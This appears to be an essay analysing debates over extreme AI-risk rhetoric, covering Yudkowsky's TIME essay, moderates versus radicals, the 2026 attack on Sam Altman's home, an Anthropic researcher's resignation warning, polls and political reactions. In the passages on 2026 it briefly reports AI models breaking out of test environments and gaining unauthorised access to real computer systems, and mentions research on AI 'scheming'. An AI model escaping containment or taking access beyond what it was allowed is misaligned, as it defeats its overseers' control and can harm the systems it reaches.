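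One reader of the interviews wrote that Yudkowsky should have realised how badly people would take the idea of "nuking" data centres without a lot of context. Another reader objected that he had never recommended nuking them, and the comment now says "bombing". If the distorted version had spread even among people who follow the field closely, it would be understandable for a chemist who knew only the headlines to believe it.

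### Are moderates more reliable?

In 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, made a different case for moderation. He used "radicals" for people who campaign for burdensome restrictions on AI, as PauseAI and MIRI do, and "moderates" for people who look for precautions easy enough that AI companies might take them. He argued that working as a moderate makes people think more carefully. He spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff, who know the technology well and notice his mistakes. Radicals, in his view, have to win over politicians and the public, who know little about AI and engage with it only briefly, so they learn to grab attention and get less practice at being right.

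Shlegeris admitted that moderates can become too friendly with the companies they advise. He also said that moderates' advantage in careful thinking was not a strong reason to believe their overall strategy was correct, and that he was excited about many radical projects.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates "are selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things", whereas the truth need not sound moderate. He cited two forecasts that had sounded sensible at the time: a report that put the median date for human-level AI around 2050, and a much-discussed estimate that the existential risk from AI was about 5%. In his view, people who try to follow reality end up outside the comfortable consensus, and those inside it then call them extremists.

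The first forecast now looks too late, given recent progress. The second has not failed, since nobody yet knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Other participants pointed out that Yudkowsky had got the date of the first report wrong and misdescribed a step in the second. They also objected that a couple of bad forecasts by moderates are weak evidence about moderates in general. The same objection applies to Ben Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's own failed predictions.

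Another participant noticed that the two men were partly arguing about different things. Shlegeris was defending moderate strategies, while Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs, and a person can have either without the other. Someone who thinks extinction is 95% likely might still work on persuading a company to run one more safety test, and someone who thinks it is 5% likely might want a worldwide ban because they consider 5% far too high.

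Yudkowsky's point exposes a weakness in the good-cop, bad-cop approach. If Bengio gains listeners because Yudkowsky makes him look reasonable, they are trusting him for a reason unrelated to whether he is right. Scientists should be harder to win over this way than the public, though nobody has tested this. Shlegeris's argument also matters for scientists, because an essay written to catch the attention of TIME's readers leaves out much of what technically minded sceptics would want to know, and they may take the gaps as a sign of weak reasoning.

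### Why academics distrusted the field

Academics' distrust of AI safety has causes other than talk of doom. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their attitude to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

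The article traces this reputation mainly to how the field works. Much of its research appears on its own internet forum instead of in journals or at conferences. A small group of donors funds much of the work, and many of the researchers live with, date or work alongside one another. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore the existing literature and reinvent its methods. Krueger has written that unsupported claims on the forum lead some established researchers to think its users know very little and are very sure of themselves. That complaint is about overconfidence in technical claims, such as the idea that advanced AIs will be rational agents, not about forecasts of extinction or airstrikes.

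Krueger and Saphra both work on AI, so they are describing their own colleagues. A psychologist would probably know less than they do about the field's publishing habits and more about its headlines. The article's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for a large share of AI safety research. If anything, this makes the article's criticism of the field's donors more credible.

The events of 2023 don't seem to have put young computer scientists off AI safety. Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in universities, and applications to MATS, a training programme for the field, rose about twentyfold in three years. Jobs and money explain some of that growth, and professors may still be contemptuous of the field even if their students are eager to join it.

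Insularity could still make spillover worse. In the earlier Bayesian example, a second warning counted for less if the listener lumped the two speakers together. A scientist who learns that two researchers share a forum, a donor and a circle of friends has some reason to treat their opinions as one. Transformer reports a similar argument from critics of research on "scheming" (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals), who noted that most of the papers came from overlapping authors in a tight-knit community and warned of groupthink. They still took the risk seriously and wanted more rigorous experiments. Critics who reason this way discount moderate researchers because of their ties to the community, and their reasoning would apply even if no one had made an extreme statement.

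### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The argument over extreme rhetoric became more urgent in April 2026, after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A week later, Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* reported that the authorities had charged a 20-year-old Texas man with throwing an incendiary device at the house. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and hit its glass doors with a chair. Police said he was carrying an anti-AI document, which suggested that he feared AI threatened human existence. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Two days after the attack, there was a report of gunfire near the house. When the article appeared, police had released the first suspects in that case and were still investigating.

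Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He divided people into those who expect AI to bring abundance and "doomers", who he said have a very dark view of humanity.

Gizmodo's writer agreed that the rhetoric had been out of control for years, but blamed the AI companies for much of it. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", later described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us", and signed the extinction statement of May 2023. The writer thought company heads had used such warnings partly as a sales tactic and were now telling everyone to calm down.

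Altman's own record weakens Lehane's accusation as an argument against the companies' critics, but it doesn't settle whether frightening words contributed to the attack. The document is some evidence that fear of AI contributed, but it doesn't show whose warnings the man had absorbed or whether he would have turned violent over something else. Yudkowsky had called for states to enforce a treaty and had explicitly distinguished this from private violence. A reader who becomes convinced that everyone is about to die might not respect that distinction, so predicting doom with near-certainty carries a real risk even if the speaker never mentions force. If that risk is a reason to stay silent, it applies to Altman's remarks as well as Yudkowsky's.

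The attack changes which research is relevant to moderate scientists. An essay that proposes airstrikes expresses a radical aim, but a firebomb is a radical tactic, and the moderates Rohlinger studied had to distance themselves when violence began. Lehane's division into two camps also leaves no place for moderates, which Simpson and colleagues thought could turn a helpful flank effect into a harmful one. An economist who signed the May statement and wants independent safety tests would be in the same camp as a man accused of arson, and so would Altman, because he signed it too.

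### Feared or shown?

None of the evidence here shows that spillover has reached scientists with moderate views, meaning that their colleagues trust them less because of what a more radical person said or did. The experts who worried about extreme voices were reporting a fear rather than an observed effect. The academics' suspicion of AI safety is real, but much of it is older than the TIME essay and has other causes. *Nature*'s editorial against "fearmongering" is at most a possible example of spillover.

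The best experimental evidence suggests that one group's extreme aims have little or no effect on how people view a more moderate group, at least among Americans reading about two groups they didn't know. Scientists could react differently, because they often judge a claim by the research community it comes from. If they do, some moderates will be at more risk than others. Martin Rees was an eminent astrophysicist long before the TIME essay, and few of his colleagues would mistake him for a follower of Yudkowsky. They could more easily make that mistake about a young researcher who posts on the same forum as Yudkowsky and depends on the same donors.

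## Did stark warnings open the public and political debate?

Yudkowsky's defenders can grant that he put some scientists off and still believe he did more good than harm. They argue that by taking an extreme position first, he made it safer for respected people to take milder ones. In their view, a professor who brought up human extinction before 2023 risked sounding like a crank, but could ask for safety tests and sound cautious after Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes in a TIME article.

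The argument that stark warnings opened the debate relies on the Overton window, the range of ideas considered acceptable in public discussion. Policy analyst Joseph Overton developed the concept in the 1990s, as Lichtenberg explains in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). The window shifts as people repeat ideas that once sounded fringe. Unlike the radical flank effect, which concerns how much support moderates get, the Overton argument concerns whether they dare to speak at all.

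The argument is strongest if many people already hold the belief in private but keep quiet because they take everyone else's silence as a sign that few agree. Yudkowsky has no university post to protect, so he could break that silence at less risk than a professor could. A campaign careful to avoid offense may also fail to interest people, and someone who expects extinction may well prefer ridicule to being ignored.

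The TIME essay deserves credit for opening the debate only if people had been holding back before it appeared and stopped partly because of it. Showing that they spoke more freely afterwards isn't enough.

### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares argued for blunt speech in 2025, a few months before he and Yudkowsky published their book. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he wrote that listeners tend to treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if you seem ashamed of it, and are more likely to treat the threat as obvious and serious if you do.

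Soares described a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. They were trying not to alarm the official, and their boldest remark was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. Some people told Soares that officials in such conversations just say what they think their supporters want to hear, and he could not share enough details to prove otherwise.

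Early readers of the book gave him somewhat better evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they didn't have time. They also reached well-known people through friends of friends, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry, and most of these people endorsed the book.

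Bernanke is an economist and Church is a geneticist, so their endorsements show that a very stark warning does not repel every outside scientist. The endorsements don't show what either man believed beforehand, and people often recommend books they only partly agree with.

Soares acknowledged that his sample was selective. Few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, some of whom praised the book in private. No member of Congress was yet willing to endorse it publicly. So by his account, more than two years after the TIME essay, politicians who shared his worry still did not feel safe saying so.

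Soares and a friend also drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would essentially have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write the bill, thought it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid. He noted that Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance argued against AI regulation as though AI were an ordinary industry, saying that rules would handicap the US against China or benefit established companies. He added that people who think everyone is about to die look suspicious when they ask for annual reports.

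Soares admitted that the fate of the bill fitted both views. When the endorsements came in, the friend conceded that they were "slightly breaking" his picture of the Overton window, but pointed out that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023. The friend's point seriously limits the use of Soares's experience to defend the TIME essay, because by 2025 Hinton had a Nobel Prize and hundreds of experts had signed the extinction statement, so a blunt speaker could cite authorities that Yudkowsky had lacked.

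Soares used "courage" to mean naming the problem plainly, and he was not defending every kind of extreme speech. He accepted that sounding arrogant or overconfident annoys people and can cause a backlash. One reader commenting on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* agreed with him despite rejecting the thesis that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". The reader wrote that anyone who merely thinks the threat is real and that society should do more about it should say so without embarrassment.

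Others had reservations. One warned that treating a contested belief as obvious makes listeners wonder whether you think they are idiots. Another pointed out that people have learned to ignore anyone who asks them to worry about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Soares agreed with the second point, and thought that people who privately consider the danger large do a lot of damage by arguing only from a tiny chance.

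A researcher who thinks the risk is 10% and says so plainly follows Soares's advice as faithfully as Yudkowsky does. The success of plain speech is therefore weak evidence that announcing near-certain doom or proposing airstrikes is useful.

The blogger Scott Alexander has summed up the dispute as a difference over whom to address. One side wants to stay on good terms with academia, and the other thinks the public wants plain speech. Both could be right about their own audience, since the same warning may prompt a voter to write to her senator but make a chemist stop reading.

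### What the TIME essay could have caused

The order of events in 2023 limits how much credit or blame the essay can get.

| Date | Event | Possible contribution of the TIME essay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | None |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | None |
| 29 March | The Future of Life Institute's pause letter appears | None to the letter itself, which Yudkowsky was answering; perhaps some later signatures |
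| 29 March | TIME publishes the essay | |
| 30 March | A reporter quotes the essay at the White House | The question itself |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public | Perhaps some encouragement, though he gave another reason |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its extinction statement | Could have made signing easier or harder |

Public figures and respectable publications were already discussing extinction by AI before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, and did not need his call for airstrikes to make the subject acceptable. That March, someone who often met people nervous about raising the subject compiled *The Overton Window widens* to reassure them, finding examples in about an hour. The list included a New York Times column by Ezra Klein, articles in TIME and Vox, and an essay in which Bill Gates asked whether a machine might decide that humans are a threat.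 A reader added an interview with Hinton, who had said of AI wiping out humanity that "it's not inconceivable". In one poll on the list, 55% of Americans said AI could eventually pose an existential threat.

Yudkowsky's earlier warnings may have helped, though. One reader of the list wrote that many entrepreneurs and investors he knew were engaging with the subject for the first time. To his surprise, they took it seriously, and they had begun to call Yudkowsky just "Eliezer" since his interview on the podcast Bankless. Another reader had liked AI safety when it meant making systems safe and understandable, but now saw a movement of fear and opposition to progress. He wrote that he "hadn't appreciated the sheer darkness of the worldview". He objected mainly to restrictions on AI and did not say he thought the danger was any smaller. Neither reader identified himself as a scientist.

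The essay's one undoubted effect was to prompt a question to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, the next day. Peter Doocy of Fox News first cited the pause letter and asked her whether the government would regulate AI. She replied that the administration had addressed many of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, released the previous October, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's forecast that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she would agree that this did not sound good. The White House (2023) transcript records laughter in the room and then from Jean-Pierre. When Doocy asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?", she repeated that a comprehensive process was under way.

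Karine Jean-Pierre later thanked Peter Doocy "for the drama" and referred Fox News to the National Security Council, which had not commented more than 24 hours later, according to the network's *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. The Independent's report on the exchange, Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (2023), focused on her laughter.

This episode offers some support to both sides. The essay brought human extinction into the White House briefing room within a day. But a question about the milder letter had come a minute earlier and received a proper answer, while the question about the essay was met with a laugh. Doocy's delivery may partly explain the laugh, since Jean-Pierre remarked on it and her answers to the two questions differed little in substance. The essay did not immediately change how legislators talked. The two senators whom Fox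 News quoted that week, Mike Rounds and Gary Peters, spoke about ethics, privacy and committee hearings.

Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks. According to Lichtenberg, he told The New York Times that he no longer thought general AI was decades away. He was responding to the technology, and he had already called extinction conceivable before the TIME essay came out, so the essay at most made his departure look less eccentric.

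The extinction statement gives the best evidence that respected people had been holding back. In The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of doomers. The organisers wrote in the preamble to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. This is almost exactly the Overton argument that people were silent because they underestimated how many others agreed. But the organisers broke the silence with one mild sentence and a list of famous names. Goudarzi (2023), reporting on the statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, dated the growing concern to the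 release of ChatGPT.

Max Tegmark, who helped to organise the pause letter, gave a similar account of its purpose. In Albergotti's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023), he said people had been afraid to speak for fear of "being branded Luddite scaremongers", and that his key goal was to make them feel safe. Six months later, he thought the letter had succeeded, because the Senate was holding hearings and politicians suddenly felt comfortable asking questions. Organisers tend to overrate their own work, and some of those hearings would have happened anyway. In the week the letter appeared, Peters told Fox News that his committee had recently held a hearing on AI and that he intended to hold more.

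When Hinton, Hendrycks and Tegmark explained why people began to speak, none of them credited Yudkowsky's essay. This is not conclusive, since a professor who found it easier to sign the May statement because Yudkowsky had made it look moderate might not have noticed, and would have had little reason to say so. Sam Altman did credit Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind to find funding, but that help came long before the essay.

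Some reactions from the days after the essay are consistent with it having made the letter look moderate. In *Widening Overton Window*, an online discussion of the sudden attention, one commenter called the letter "flimsy and vague" but was glad of it because he wanted governments to regulate AI. He dismissed Yudkowsky's fear of runaway intelligence as an ungrounded distraction. He may have held both opinions before the essay. Another participant saw a chance for "real conversation", as in the first months of Covid-19, before it became politicised. A third expected American politics to turn AI into tribal warfare.

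### The lull of 2025

Any opening that the warnings of 2023 created in the debate did not last. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that by late 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, was declaring that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Many users had found GPT-5 disappointing that August, and investors were talking about a bubble. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September, but even so stark a warning could not by itself outweigh the disappointment with GPT-5.

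Hinton told Obsolete's author that the biggest change of recent years was that "people who are hard to dismiss" were now calling AI dangerous, citing former Google CEO Eric Schmidt as an example. On this view, the speaker's standing matters more than how stark the warning is. Someone who accepts the Overton argument could reply that Schmidt would not have spoken out unless others had done so first, but Schmidt would have to confirm that.

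Congress had also lost interest in AI after a series of closed-door Senate briefings in 2023, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Two years of argument did not change this, but legislators took notice in 2026 when Anthropic decided its Claude Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public.

### The alarm of September 2026

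On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

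Colleagues still at Anthropic backed Coxon almost at once. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a not unreasonable estimate.

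This is a much clearer case of one person's speech prompting others to speak than anything in 2023, since Hubinger and Marks were answering Coxon directly. But it doesn't vindicate extreme framing. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone, not that it almost certainly would, and Hubinger's figure allows for an almost 90% chance of survival over the decade. Neither called for military force. Their warnings were so alarming because they came from the people building the technology.

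Similar warnings by insiders had attracted far less attention. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he accused it of neglecting safety for "shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and drew about a million views in two days. Because the messages were so alike, Lichtenberg looked to their setting to explain the difference in attention.

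Anger about data centres contributed to the change. Several polling organisations found that public opinion turned against the centres in February and March 2026, and by September more than 70% of Americans opposed having one nearby. The technology had also changed. That summer, PBS reported, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In July, roughly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By contrast, when Hinton gave his warning after leaving Google in 2023, almost nothing else in the news supported it.

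Lichtenberg also suggested that the post may have set off an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, so they repeat it, which makes it seem even more plausible. Small accidents, such as who shares a post in the first hour, can decide which post starts a cascade. Cascades can spread both true and false warnings, so 150 million views are not evidence for or against the danger. The view count also doesn't show how many people saw the post or how many of them agreed with it.

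Many people thought the affair was a publicity stunt. Anthropic was weeks away from a planned stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that observers saw Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". In June, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". Coxon answered that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

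That is a good answer for Coxon but does not cover Hubinger and Marks, who kept their jobs. But warning of doom would be a risky way to sell shares. David Sacks responded by demanding that the listing stop until someone had investigated the claims. An insider has more authority than Yudkowsky, but people are more suspicious of an insider's motives.

Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, the silence that Hendrycks described in 2023 had only partly ended, and some of the most powerful people in the field still thought, three and a half years after the TIME essay, that speaking frankly would harm them in some way.

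### The public

As the warnings accumulated, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals in the United States but barely changed among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Stark warnings reached both groups, so the warnings alone cannot explain the difference. Liberals may have become warier of an industry close to the Trump administration. The commenter who feared tribal warfare in 2023 was at least partly right, since concern now differs between the two political groups.

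Many voters also thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not treat it as a leading political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken three months before Coxon's post. In the poll, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Perhaps they felt helpless, or gave the pollster an answer they did not feel strongly about.

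Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll taken after Coxon's post, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Being concerned about a threat is weaker than thinking it likely, so the difference between 27% and 73% can't be attributed to Coxon. Respondents were still much more worried about people using AI to harm one another.

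The public also prefers a milder remedy than Yudkowsky's. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These surveys covered voters and adults in one country, and we can infer little from them about how a physicist or biologist would weigh the evidence.

### Politicians

Politicians changed their language more dramatically. Within two days of the post, Senator Chris Murphy described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Ted Cruz, who had spent years opposing regulation that might slow America's race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails. Representative Don Beyer said he hoped "warnings like these" would help his colleagues see the need for swift action, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international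 treaty on superintelligence.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the strongest evidence for the view that Yudkowsky moved the Overton window. It would halt the development of advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules, and ban superintelligence outright. That is closer to his worldwide moratorium than to the six-month pause that more mainstream figures requested in 2023. People in the White House press room had laughed at his forecast, but members of Congress were now proposing much of his domestic programme, without the airstrikes. In a Data for Progress survey reported by Common Dreams, 68% of likely voters supported the bill.

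But this resemblance doesn't show that the warnings influenced the politicians. When Axios covered the reaction to Coxon's post, it described Sanders as having already proposed a ban, so the post probably did not give him the idea. He had also campaigned against data centres. Representative Lori Trahan, who backed a different bill, cited the resignations of safety researchers, models that had broken out of their laboratories, and companies that were racing ahead regardless. She did not mention anything as old as the TIME essay.

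Cruz's change of tone is a small test of Soares's judgement. Early in 2025, Cruz asked Elon Musk on his podcast how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. Some of Soares's friends found the senator dismissive and took it as a bad sign, but Soares was encouraged that Cruz was thinking about the subject at all. After Coxon's post, Cruz brought up the interview on a talk show and recalled that Musk had put the chance of AI killing everyone at 20%, according to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’*. Soares seems to have read him correctly, though the 20% figure Cruz remembered came from a billionaire who builds AI himself.

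Officials could still reject the warning without embarrassment. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called it a "doom loop" and trusted the free market and cooperation with government to limit the harm. The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, which may have made him less receptive.

### Scientists

A wider Overton window lets outside scientists say more to colleagues about AI doom without seeming odd. A biologist who had privately worried about extinction could mention it more easily in late 2026 than in 2022, and one who had never considered it might at least have become curious. But a claim isn't more likely to be true because it has become acceptable to discuss, and a scientist who suspects that it is popular because of a cascade should give its popularity very little weight. The AI agents that escaped their test environments are better evidence,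 of the kind that the sceptical forecasters of 2023 had said would sway them.

Although Cal Newport is a computer scientist and not an outside scientist, his response to Coxon and Hubinger shows how someone can support action without accepting the forecast. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he called their rhetoric "deranged". He rejects the existential risk because he does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. Yet he wants the companies to stop building one kind of agent, which has hacking tools and few safeguards and runs for days without supervision. He concluded that it might be time for Congress to act.

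The warning seems to have made Newport angrier at the companies without making him think extinction any more likely. He was reacting to a claim that the risk was over 10%, so warnings can provoke contempt even when they don't present doom as nearly certain. A survey would need to cover both p(doom) and regulation to show that he is a sceptic on the first but an ally on the second.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was another ally of this kind. He called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products and considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks. But he told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. Three years earlier, in 2023, he had similarly called extinction scenarios "not that concrete."
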